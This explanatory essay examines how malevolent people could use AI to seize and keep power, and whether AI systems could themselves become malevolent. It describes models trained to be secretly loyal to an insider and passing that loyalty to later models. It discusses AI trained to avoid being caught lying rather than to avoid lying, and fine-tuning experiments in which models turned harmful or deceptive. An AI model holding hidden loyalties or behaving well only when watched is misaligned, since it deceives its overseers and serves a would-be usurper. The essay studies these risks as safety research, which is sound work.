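A 2025 report from the research group Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

One route is for a government to openly build military AI that is loyal to the head of state and obeys even illegal orders. A human soldier can refuse to fire on parliament, but these systems wouldn't refuse. Nobody would need to hack them, because the government would have designed them to obey, and that choice might look like ordinary military discipline.

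Someone inside an AI company might also train a system to be secretly loyal to him while behaving normally. Since companies use their current models to help build new ones, this loyalty could spread to later models, including those that the army and the civil service use. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) compares the result to a government staffed by foreign double agents.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A group with sole access to a far superior AI could run millions of copies to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons, while its opponents had only weaker systems. Companies already use some unreleased models internally.

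*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post about an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, argues that such hacking abilities reduce the number of people needed to carry out a coup. The plotters wouldn't need overwhelming force if they could disable the right systems at the right moment. Even without AI, a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

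Someone who seized a country would still be far from controlling the world. The country might come to dominate the world by outgrowing everyone else. Suppose it starts with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would have 99% of world output after about 25 years. A company starting with 1% would need about 40 years at the same rates. Either would have to keep its lead for decades while everyone else tried to copy its technology, so this route looks doubtful unless growth becomes much faster still.

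nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, tries to put numbers on the routes. The pseudonymous author gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

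These figures combine one person's gut estimates with a simple model that is also based on gut estimates, and they cover good rulers as well as bad ones. The ranking is more useful than the numbers, and others have reached it independently. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought governments were much more likely to take over AI companies than to lose to them.

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual changes could be as dangerous as deliberate power grabs. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, for example, governments might slowly come to serve those companies instead of voters. 80,000 Hours reports that experts disagree about which of these dynamics matters most. The answer affects how much dark traits matter, because a coup selects for people willing to betray colleagues and break the law, while a slow economic shift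 might empower whoever happened to own shares in the right companies.

### What would have to go wrong

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, lists what would have to happen for a malevolent person to ruin the long-term future through AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can. Humanity has to build AGI, and then at least one of these has to happen:

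- A malevolent person runs their own AI project and deploys an AGI that no other AGI immediately overpowers. The project may have been a serious competitor all along, or it may have caught up with secrets stolen from the leading project.
- A malevolent person gains control of the leading project's AGI and gives it their values. They could do this as a key employee, through a political institution that can coerce the company, or by hacking the AGI in a way that nobody can reverse.
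- A person whose wishes are nasty but not catastrophic tries to build them into an AGI, and something makes the result much worse. The AGI might extrapolate the wishes to what the person would want after long reflection, or the training might go wrong. The person might also simply reverse the goals of a benevolent AGI.

The first of these looks unlikely. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A thief who stole the best model would still need huge numbers of chips to run it, and would face an owner with the same model and more chips.

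Control of the leading project is more plausible, particularly through politics. A head of government might be able to nationalise the project or threaten the company until it complied. This fits nonplus's ranking, although Buhler didn't estimate probabilities himself.

The third route is the most speculative because it requires a bad actor and then a further accident or misjudgement. An AI's goals have been reversed by mistake on a tiny scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward for an early language model, and it learned to write the sexually explicit text that human raters had been told to mark down. But Buhler notes that a reversal would be catastrophic only if the original AI cared about welfare and wanted as much of it as possible. Reversing the goal of an AI built to follow the user's instructions would mostly make it useless.

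Every route also depends on the person's values. For the first two, Buhler requires someone who values punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. That excludes most people with dark traits, who don't care whom they hurt. This requirement makes the scenario less likely, but also means the list omits some catastrophes. A callous dictator who only wanted to rule forever would not meet it, but could still permanently exclude everyone else from power.

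The harm also depends on the AI adopting its master's values, which is doubtful. If nobody can make a superintelligent AI do what they want, a malevolent person can't either, and the AI might turn on him. To use it anyway, he would have to be confident that he could control it, or too reckless to care.

These conditions aren't independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply separate guesses at their probabilities. Technical progress that lets a decent government control its AI would help a tyrant do the same. 80,000 Hours also points out that people willing to seize power by force are more likely than average to have other dark traits.

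### Four kinds of harm

Althaus and Baumann describe several ways a malevolent person with advanced AI could do lasting damage. These involve different traits, and most don't require any wish to hurt people.

Recklessness comes mainly from psychopathy, which is linked to extreme risk-taking. A highly psychopathic person running an AI project might ignore warning signs or skip safety tests, and release a system that nobody can control. Narcissism could have the same effect, since people who think they can't be wrong tend to ignore warnings. The released system could cause human extinction, even though the person responsible never wanted that and would die too. Fairly ordinary people might take the same risks if they feared losing a race, so dark traits increase a danger that would exist without them.

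Threats and failed bargaining are more typical of Machiavellianism, though psychopathy and narcissism also contribute. All three are linked to the use of "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. Suppose two states are in a dispute, and each can commit its AI systems to a devastating attack unless the other gives way. If only one side commits, the other backs down, but if both commit, both attacks go ahead. When each leader independently has a 10% chance of committing, the chance of disaster is 1%. It rises to 5% if one leader is replaced by someone who commits half the time, and to 25% if both are.

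How people behave at work is weak evidence of how they would handle such a crisis, and a shrewd manipulator might be more careful than most. But AI could make the problem worse by carrying out threats automatically, with no chance for a frightened official to hesitate. It could also learn its controller's unwillingness to compromise and apply it in conflicts he never hears about.

Permanent rule appeals most to narcissists, who want admiration, and to Machiavellian people, who want power. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A Roman emperor with obedient AI might have kept slavery forever, even if he was not especially cruel by the standards of his time.

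The last kind of harm is suffering that someone inflicts for its own sake. Even the worst torturers have been limited because victims die and torture takes time and willing staff. AI could remove these limits. If digital minds (conscious computer programs) are possible and can suffer, a sadist could copy them, run them faster than a human brain and prevent them from dying. A million such minds running at a hundred times human speed would experience 100 million years in one year. Nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer. If none can, this harm would be limited to humans and animals, though a ruler with obedient machines could still torture very many of them.

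Only this last kind of harm requires sadism or hatred. If nobody got hurt, the reckless developer would be relieved, and the extortionist would rather have the money than carry out his threat anyway. The permanent ruler could be happy with contented subjects who worshipped him. But a sadist would not get what he wanted, and neither would someone who hated a group of people and thought they deserved to suffer, even if he took no pleasure in watching it. Hatred can make the other harms worse, for instance when a vengeful loser carries out a threat that can no longer gain him anything, but they can happen without it.

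The first three kinds are more likely, because callousness and love of power are presumably more common than sadism, but the fourth could be far worse.

### Rivals, helpers and self-control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power alone is not a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. Dark traits could explain the harm, so the argument depends mostly on whether the usual corrections would fail.

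Rivals with their own AI might limit the harm a malevolent person could do. Cotra agrees that the leading companies have been within a few months of each other, but argues that the same lead could become a huge gap in ability once AI speeds up AI research. A three-month lead would make the leader's systems only 19% more capable if capability doubled every year, but eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

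This reply holds only if the acceleration is very fast and the leader keeps its discoveries secret. The secrecy is somewhat doubtful, because *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that competitors, and eventually freely available models, will match new hacking abilities. Rivals may then be able to prevent one person from ruling the world but not several people from each ruling part of it. A foreign government with equally good AI does little to help the subjects of a dictator whose police and army are machines. Rival states could also threaten each other with disaster, a danger that a single world ruler would not face.

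Others doubt that anyone could seize power without a lot of human help. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing hard power, the kind that rests on military force, is much harder than many people suggest. Steckler is writing about AI systems that act on their own, but hackers and company executives would face many of the same obstacles because they too would start without an army. The objection is much weaker against heads of government, whom nonplus considers most dangerous, because they already have an army and the legal authority to decide what equipment it buys and whom that equipment obeys.

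An attempt to seize power today would still need thousands of human accomplices. Armies have good reasons not to hand their weapons over to AI quickly, but fear of losing a war could make them hurry. AI systems might also refuse to help. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how willing language models are to help users shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies forbid assisting illegitimate concentration of power. Such a rule offers little protection against someone who can retrain the model.

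Finally, impulsiveness keeps many callous people from power, though not the patient ones. AI could weaken this protection. An AI assistant could help a ruler who can't keep to a plan by drafting it, tracking every detail and warning him about mistakes. Or he might ignore its advice and use AI to have his worst orders carried out faster. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. AI systems that obeyed only the president would have carried out such an order without checking with Schlesinger.

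## Would a malevolent ruler become kinder with security or reflection?

Security would probably make a callous ruler less dangerous, but it gives a sadist no reason to stop. Reflection should help mainly if the ruler's cruelty depends on a mistaken belief, or if the ruler is already ashamed of it. In surveys, people with dark traits tend to mildly dislike those traits, yet few people want to change them. None of these surveys covers anyone with great power.

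### The argument from abundance

Much cruelty is a means to something else. A dictator tortures a general to find out who else is plotting, or starves a province to feed his army. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, points out that people with dark traits often behave badly for reasons like these. Someone who already ruled the world and had more than enough of everything would gain less by mistreating others, so he might behave better once his power was secure.

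Abundance also lets a ruler be generous while giving up only a small share of what he has. If his economy were a thousand times the size of today's world economy, he could give away a thousandth of its output, and everyone else would share as much as the whole world now produces. Doing so would require some concern for other people, but very little.

The historical evidence that security makes rulers kinder is mixed. The Roman emperor Augustus helped draw up death lists of his enemies when he was young, but ruled fairly mildly for decades after beating his last rival. Seneca held Augustus up as a model to the young Nero, but remarked that he would not call worn-out cruelty mercy. Nero inherited a secure throne and became crueller. Stalin had defeated his main rivals in the party years before the Great Terror, but he still feared traitors. The effect depends on how secure a ruler feels, and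 a suspicious ruler with perfect surveillance might only find more people to suspect.

The research on power is also mixed. A world ruler would have a great deal of control over his own life, which is associated with less aggression, and a great deal of power over others, which is associated with more aggression.

Davidson makes an exception for sadism and revenge, which people pursue for their own sake. Abundance makes these cheaper too, since the same thousandth of the economy that could make everyone rich could also pay for torture on an enormous scale. New technology also doesn't reliably make indifferent people kinder, as factory farming shows. A commenter on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* made this point, and Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to think technological progress improves people's morality.

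In the interview that Althaus quotes, Karnofsky also says he sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming wealthy, powerful or "mind uploaded". He gives no evidence that such people stay nasty, but anyone relying on them to improve needs evidence that they would.

### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps bad desires come from ignorance or haste. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. It would act where these improved wishes were coherent and hold back where they conflicted. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls the proposal largely outdated, but the general idea of serving people's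 improved wishes is still common. Karnofsky describes a modest version, in which an aligned AI does what its user would have asked for if better informed.

Learning more may not make a sadist kinder, because his wish to hurt someone need not rest on a mistake. A man who wants to see a prisoner tortured because he wrongly thinks she poisoned his son should lose that wish when he learns the truth. But a sadist may already understand exactly what his victim feels, and enjoy it for that reason. The meta-analysis *Cold hearts and dark minds* found that psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism mainly go with a weakness in sharing other people's feelings, while the ability to understand those feelings varies from trait to trait. Extra knowledge would therefore often give these people an understanding they already have.

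The clause about being "more the people they wished they were" could make a ruler's idealized wishes kinder or crueler. If a sadist is disgusted by his urges and wants to be rid of them, an AI that followed his idealized wishes would not act on those urges. Another sadist might see compassion as weakness and wish he had less of it, in which case his idealized wishes might be worse than his present ones. His sadism is reflectively endorsed, meaning that he would still approve of it after informed and careful thought.

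If the AI extrapolated everyone's wishes, requiring coherence would offer some protection, because most people's wishes would conflict with the sadist's and the AI would not act on his. That protection is weaker against the wish to punish wrongdoers, which is far more common. But a ruler's AI would presumably extrapolate only the ruler's wishes, so nobody else's would count against his.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. A sadist would be one participant among many, and the others could argue with him or restrain him. But a ruler with total power would not need to hold such a debate or obey its conclusions. A long reflection could therefore protect people from a malevolent ruler only if it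 began before he took over.

Althaus argues that ideological fanaticism, and malevolence that a person reflectively endorses, would resist even an idealised process of reflection. Fanatics treat doubt as evil. A religious fanatic who wished to be a better person might wish to be more devout and less willing to question anything.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocracy who gains control of superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI acting in his interests might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead.

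A defender of extrapolation could answer that the AI only has to calculate what the leader would think if he knew the truth, so he would never have to live through the discovery. This seems right, but the leader would still have to choose an AI that acts on conclusions he now regards as heresy, and leave it switched on when it did. The leaders who most need correcting are the least likely to agree to that.

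Althaus doesn't know how many malevolent people are like the second sadist. He says that some people with dark traits would change them if they could and others would not.

### Do people with dark traits want to keep them?

Clinicians traditionally assumed that people with personality disorders approve of their own traits. Sharpe, Sleep and colleagues tested this with 401 American adults in *Is Personality Pathology Ego-Syntonic?* (2023). Participants rated how much they liked various traits in themselves, from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). About a week later, they completed a questionnaire measuring how much of each trait they had. The traits closest to the dark tetrad were manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity, which psychologists group as "antagonism".

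In a master's thesis of the same title, Sharpe (2022) reports that people who scored at least one standard deviation above the average in antagonism rated their liking for their own antagonism at 3.44 out of 7, against 2.06 for everyone else. This is a large difference (d = 1.15, or 1.15 standard deviations), but 3.44 is still below the neutral midpoint of 4, so on average antagonistic people disliked these traits, though less than others did.

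The ratings varied widely around that average. The standard deviation among the high scorers was 1.43, so if their ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of them liked their own antagonism. When Sharpe asked participants to pick the one trait that dominated their lives, five chose manipulativeness and five chose grandiosity. Each group rated its chosen trait 4.6 on average. Ten people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but they resemble the people Althaus worries about more closely than the other high scorers do. The ratings also didn't cover callousness or sadism, the traits that matter most here.

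People can mildly dislike a trait without wanting to lose it. Sleep, Lynam and Miller asked 497 American adults how much of each trait they had and how much they wanted, and counted a gap of at least 10 points out of 100 as a wish to change. According to Sharpe, 47% wanted to change their tendency to negative emotions, but only 9% wanted to change their antagonism, and 23% of those people wanted to be more antagonistic. So about 7% of the whole sample wanted to be less antagonistic and 2% wanted to be more so. One reason for the low figures is that most people aren't very antagonistic to begin with.

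Participants who kept their antagonism often had practical reasons. *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments* (Dolan, 2021) quotes one who said that their antagonism had damaged personal relationships, but that aggression and grandstanding brought promotions and new accounts at work. (The article mistakenly gives the 23% as a share of all participants.) This gives some support to Davidson, because a person who already ruled the world would not need antagonism to advance at work.

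*Personality disorder traits* (Sleep, Lamkin and colleagues, 2019) found that people high in pathological traits wanted lower levels than they had, but higher levels than other people wanted. If an AI turned such people into who they wished to be, they would improve but still be worse than average. The review *Do people want to change antagonistic personality traits* (2025) reports that, of the five main dimensions of personality, people consistently have the least desire to change their agreeableness and openness.

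None of these studies measures whether people would approve of their traits after careful thought. Participants tick a box in a few seconds, and reflection might lead them to approve either more or less.

### Do the traits change by themselves, or with treatment?

Narcissism declines with age, but slowly. *Development of narcissism across the life span* (Orth, Krauss and Back, 2024) combined studies that followed 37,247 people in 51 samples. Between the ages of 8 and 77, the self-promoting side of narcissism fell by 0.28 standard deviations and the antagonistic side, which includes arrogance and exploitation, fell by 0.41. People largely kept their position relative to others of the same age.

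Someone who starts two standard deviations above the average in antagonistic narcissism and declines at the normal rate will still be about 1.6 standard deviations above the original average nearly 70 years later. A dictator who takes power at 50 would undergo only part of that decline. Nobody knows what would happen to his personality after the first century if he could live indefinitely.

*Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* reports that antisocial behaviour declines sharply with age, while the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, such as manipulation and callousness, are more stable. An ageing psychopath may therefore become more patient without becoming kinder. The evidence for stability comes mostly from young people. In one study, half of the 13-year-olds whose mothers' ratings put them in the top fifth for psychopathy met the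 criteria for it at 24. That would be at least 10% of everyone in the study, far more than in ordinary samples of adults, so either the participants or the cut-off must have been unusual.

Some people can be nudged towards kindness without wanting to give up their dark traits. Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, followed 467 people for 16 weeks. *Pandora's Box*, a summary of the study, says that participants generally did not want to change their narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. But they did want to become more agreeable, and Hudson gave them tasks for this, such as donating money to charity that they would normally have spent on themselves. All three dark traits fell, and SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* reports that they fell even among people who had said they wanted to increase them.

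These results are encouraging, but they come from people who described their own personalities and agreed to do the tasks. Someone who has just spent weeks being generous may describe himself as generous whether or not he has changed much. The 2025 review says that other programmes, which made people more outgoing, organised or emotionally stable, have struggled to make them more agreeable. *Volitional Change in Pathological Traits* (Rufino, Hudson and Briskin, 2024) followed 463 students for up to 16 weeks and found that wanting to change predicted change in negative emotions and poor self-control, but it did not report this for antagonism.

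Treatment can make some psychopaths less violent. Sharpe notes that there are few controlled studies, but that therapy seems able to change violent and criminal behaviour. It is much less clear whether therapy makes psychopaths care more about their victims.

A programme at a maximum-security hospital in Canada in the 1960s and 1970s came close to forcing psychopaths to reflect. Patients spent up to 80 hours a week in group therapy, which they largely ran themselves. Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) later compared them with similar offenders who had mostly gone to prison. Among psychopaths, 77% of the treated men committed another violent offence, against 55% of the untreated men. Among the other offenders, 22% of the treated men did, against 39% of the untreated men. The psychopaths may have learned to read people better without coming to care more about them. But the men were not assigned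 to treatment at random, and the programme included LSD and other methods that no modern clinic would use, so the result is a poor guide to what good therapy could do.

All these methods need a person who volunteers or whom someone else can compel. An absolute ruler would have to volunteer.

### Three rulers

Suppose three men each gain total control of the world with obedient AI. One is callous and wants comfort, another is a narcissist who wants worship, and the third is a sadist who wants victims. A real ruler would probably be a mixture of these, but the simple cases show where security and reflection could help.

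Security should help most with the callous ruler. He hurts people who are in his way, and few will be if machines do all the work and nobody can threaten him. His subjects could live very well if he has even a little concern for others, but if he has none, he may let them starve because feeding them would take a moment's attention. He also has no reason to give up power, because free people might one day threaten his comfort. Reflection would probably change him little. He already knows that others suffer and doesn't mind, though he might not object if someone else proposed an easy way to prevent it.

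A narcissistic ruler's needs are harder to satisfy. Wealth and soldiers protect his life but not his pride, so a single joke could still feel like an attack. He might be content with billions of artificial admirers, or he might insist on sincere admiration from real people and punish those who don't feel it.

In principle, reflection should help the narcissist more than the other two, because his demands depend on a false belief about his greatness. But he would have to recognize the truth and keep believing it. *What is malevolence?* describes the American cult leader Amy Carlson, who usually believed she was a deity called "Mother God". At least twice, once in tears in front of her followers, she admitted she was an ordinary human, but these moments were brief. A ruler whose AI told him what he wanted to hear might never have such a moment.

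Security makes a sadistic ruler worse. Fear of revenge or arrest may be his main restraint, and total power removes it. Abundance gives him more victims. Realistic simulated victims that feel nothing could perhaps satisfy him, but experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering. He would therefore have to believe that the simulated victims were suffering, which means his AI would have to deceive him. An AI that served his informed wishes could not do that.

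Reflection could help a sadist who is ashamed of his desires, though nobody knows how common such sadists are. It might also help one who mainly wants to be happy. People high in sadism tended to feel worse after hurting someone in the laboratory, so he might conclude that cruelty wasn't worth it. But with advanced enough technology, he could continue being cruel without feeling worse afterward.

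## Would AI systems be less malevolent than the people who might control them?

AI systems would probably be less likely than human dictators to want people to suffer. Today's language models mostly behave kindly, and an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. But such an AI might also have no reason to keep anyone alive. An AI that learns from human writing can also pick up human spite as well as kindness. Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human seizing the world would be worse than an AI doing so. His case is stronger if the main concern is suffering rather than a wasted future.

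*What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being. An AI that turned everyone into paperclips would meet this definition without bearing anyone ill will. Callousness and cruelty tend to occur together in humans, so using one word for both does little harm, but they need not occur together in AI systems.

### Would an AI without social drives be a psychopath?

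Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies a hypothetical AI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a "reward function" scores the results of an agent's actions, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too, which penalises pain and rewards eating when hungry, among dozens of other things.

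*6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) argues that a reward it calls Approval Reward separates most people from sociopaths. It feels good when someone we are talking to is pleased with us, and bad when they aren't. We come to have these feelings about absent people too, because we imagine what they would think. Eventually we take pride in being honest even when nobody is watching.

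Suppose an engineer trains her robot with ordinary rewards, secretly pressing a button whenever she notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following the rules, which gives it no reason to follow them when she goes home. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says that such training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". An AI with the goal of making someone happy might forcibly drug them. He concludes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) of this kind would be a ruthless sociopath unless its programmers gave it something like social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to do that.

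The comparison with psychopathy partly fits, because such an AI would be callous, free of guilt and willing to manipulate people. But it needn't be impulsive, and it would have no wounded pride or grudges, so it would take revenge only when that was useful, for example to deter others. It would resemble the patient, strategic psychopath whom Althaus and Baumann fear, but without the human motives for cruelty.

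This is a prediction about systems that nobody has built, and the evidence for it comes from much weaker reinforcement-learning programs, which often found loopholes in their rewards. Byrnes accepts that language models are different, because they get most of their abilities from imitating human writing, and most humans aren't ruthless. But he doesn't think imitation can produce a superintelligence. If millions of language models were sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, they could build up new sciences, as humans have done, only if they had some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this has to depend on whether the ideas achieve the models' goals, and that after enough centuries this selection would outweigh whatever the models had learned from people.

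A reader replied that humans are a counterexample. People also keep the ideas that get them what they want, yet most stay fairly decent because their social instincts influence what they want. A good enough imitation of humans might inherit those instincts and keep them as it learned. The reader still expected developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

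So the two mostly disagree about whether kindness a model has learned by imitation would survive extensive training for results. Language models have become much more inventive since Byrnes wrote the post in February 2026, so his low opinion of what they can discover looks dated. That doesn't refute his conclusion, because he also said that anyone who got language models to go far beyond human knowledge would do it by training them to pursue results, and that this would make them ruthless too.

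### Copying human kindness

Byrnes hopes programmers can copy some human social drives into an AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes four of these drives. Sympathy Reward makes us feel good when a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes us feel good when a friend thinks well of us. Byrnes would leave out the other two: Schadenfreude Reward, which makes us enjoy an enemy's suffering, and Provocation Reward, which makes us want to pick fights with enemies.

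In his theory, the drives towards enemies are the drives towards friends with the sign reversed. If that is right, kindness and spite come from the same mechanism, and a programmer who copied it without fully understanding it could get both. The resulting AI might want anyone it classed as an enemy to suffer, whereas an AI with no social drives would not.

Another risk is that an AI that perfectly copied human nature could turn out callous. Nearly everyone is born with roughly the same drives, and most people grow up among others who try to teach them kindness, but perhaps 1 to 5% still end up with worrying levels of dark traits. If giving AIs the same drives and a similar upbringing produced callousness equally often, each newly trained AI would have a 1 to 5% chance of being callous. Running a million copies of one AI wouldn't reduce this risk, because all the copies would have the same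 character. Engineers could test an AI and discard it if it seemed callous, which nobody can do with a person, but a patient, psychopathic AI would be likely to pass the tests.

Leaving out the drives towards enemies should reduce the risk of sadism, but the other two drives could also fail. Sympathy on its own might lead a superintelligence to strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. The outcome also depends on whom the AI sympathises with. An AI might feel nothing for people, as most people feel nothing for bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on them.

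The desire for approval might stop restraining an AI once it became powerful enough. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could be certain that no human would ever catch it. But Byrnes also says that people care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch them. He thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power. The experiments in which power made people more selfish give some support to the pessimistic view. Human drives are hard to change, but programmers might be able to adjust an AI's drives so that its honesty didn't depend on being watched.

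### Narrow training can make a language model malicious

Experiments on language models show that they can acquire something like dark traits by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little more on a small set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves and called for an end to the human race (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

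The headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point this out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and report a much larger replication. They trained each model on flawed code and, separately, on secure code, and counted only the difference in results. GPT-4o again became worse, by 13 percentage points on their general test and 23 on a test of deception. Of 12 open models, each trained this way twice, only two became clearly worse both times, and three more did so once.

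The two models that did so consistently were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across all the models tested, size correlated at .67 with how much worse they became. This is some reason to worry about larger models, though 13 models are too few to say much about untested sizes.

One prompt was an unfinished sentence about what the writer would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote that it would end the friendship after it had been trained on secure code, but after training on flawed code it wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life before shooting them. This is a single example that the researchers chose to print, but the revenge is recognisably human, and an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have no reason to describe it.

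Developers may be able to avoid such accidents. The models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before their behaviour got worse, so stopping the training early usually prevented the problem with little loss of coding ability. Stopping early won't help against someone who wants a malicious model.

Other training material has produced higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. On 168 prompts about other subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

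Low rates of misaligned answers are harder to interpret. *Position* (2026), a sceptical paper, fine-tuned models on harmless preferences, either aesthetic or scatological. By the usual scoring rule, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. Other researchers had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately harmful code. A rate of about 5% may therefore show only that fine-tuning has disturbed the model. A rate of 30% would be difficult to explain this way, but studies use different questions and different AI judges, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

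"Misaligned" also covers much more than malevolence. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour. Two of these, making up facts and flattering the user, require no ill will, and none was specifically sadism. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in very different ways. An earlier study found that training on flawed code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice tended to make them recommend harmful things.

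Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread like this. The model may infer from the examples what sort of person would write them, or the effect may come from the training process itself. A third possibility is that the model already contains a villainous character, learned from human writing, and fine-tuning brings it out.

### Looking for the villain inside the model

Researchers can use persona vectors to test the third view. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. To find a vector for "evil", researchers have the model write some answers as an evil character and others as a harmless one. They average the activations for each set, then subtract the harmless average from the evil one to get a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should make the text more evil,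 and subtracting it should make it less evil.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such directions appear during training. They used OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers have published snapshots from throughout training. A usable "evil" direction existed after 0.22% of the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In one comparison, adding an "evil" vector raised the average evil score of the model's writing from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100.

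Vectors taken from very early snapshots of the model still worked on the finished assistant. Later training, mainly the stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer, weakened their effect but didn't eliminate it. So training a model to be kind seems to weaken its villainous persona without removing it.

This evil includes sadism. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives a definition of the "evil" persona for such experiments, in which evil entities "derive satisfaction from human pain". Moskvoretskii and colleagues also had an AI judge sort the evil passages by motive: harm as a means to an end, harm after a blow to the ego, harm in the name of an ideal, or harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common as training went on.

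The passages came from prompts that asked for an evil character, so they don't mean the model was developing a preference for cruelty. Novels and news reports contain many sadists, and a model that couldn't write like one would be worse at predicting text. The study does show that the ability to act like a sadist appears early and survives safety training, and that anyone with access to the model's internals can easily strengthen it.

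### What a personality test means for a model

Researchers have also given language models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Before any fine-tuning, the models averaged 2.7 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, 2.7 for narcissism and 2.2 for psychopathy.

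The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other questionnaires, filled in with the darkest possible answers. As few as 36 questions were enough to change the models. Models trained on the Machiavellian answers scored 4.2 for Machiavellianism on the new test, but their scores for psychopathy and narcissism also rose, to 3.9 and 3.6. Models trained on all the dark questionnaires approved of harm 44% of the time, instead of 22%, in moral dilemmas where it did little good. They also told about 1.4 selfish lies out of a possible 3, instead of 1.0.

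These patterns resemble those of 318 people who took many of the same tests, but less closely than Lulla and her colleagues argue. For example, the narcissistic models lied most, and lying was one of the best predictors of narcissism in the human sample. But the statistical model behind that human result predicted narcissism no better than guessing the average.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, show more directly why a score can mislead. They strengthened "features" in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model. Features are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable ideas. They found one set by comparing the model's dark and kind answers, and another by searching feature labels for words such as "narcissistic". Then they gave the model a questionnaire about itself and a set of everyday scenarios, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake for personal gain. Both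 were scored from 1 (least dark) to 5 (darkest).

| Condition | Questionnaire | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features found by comparing answers | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Features found by their labels | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Instruction to act Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 |

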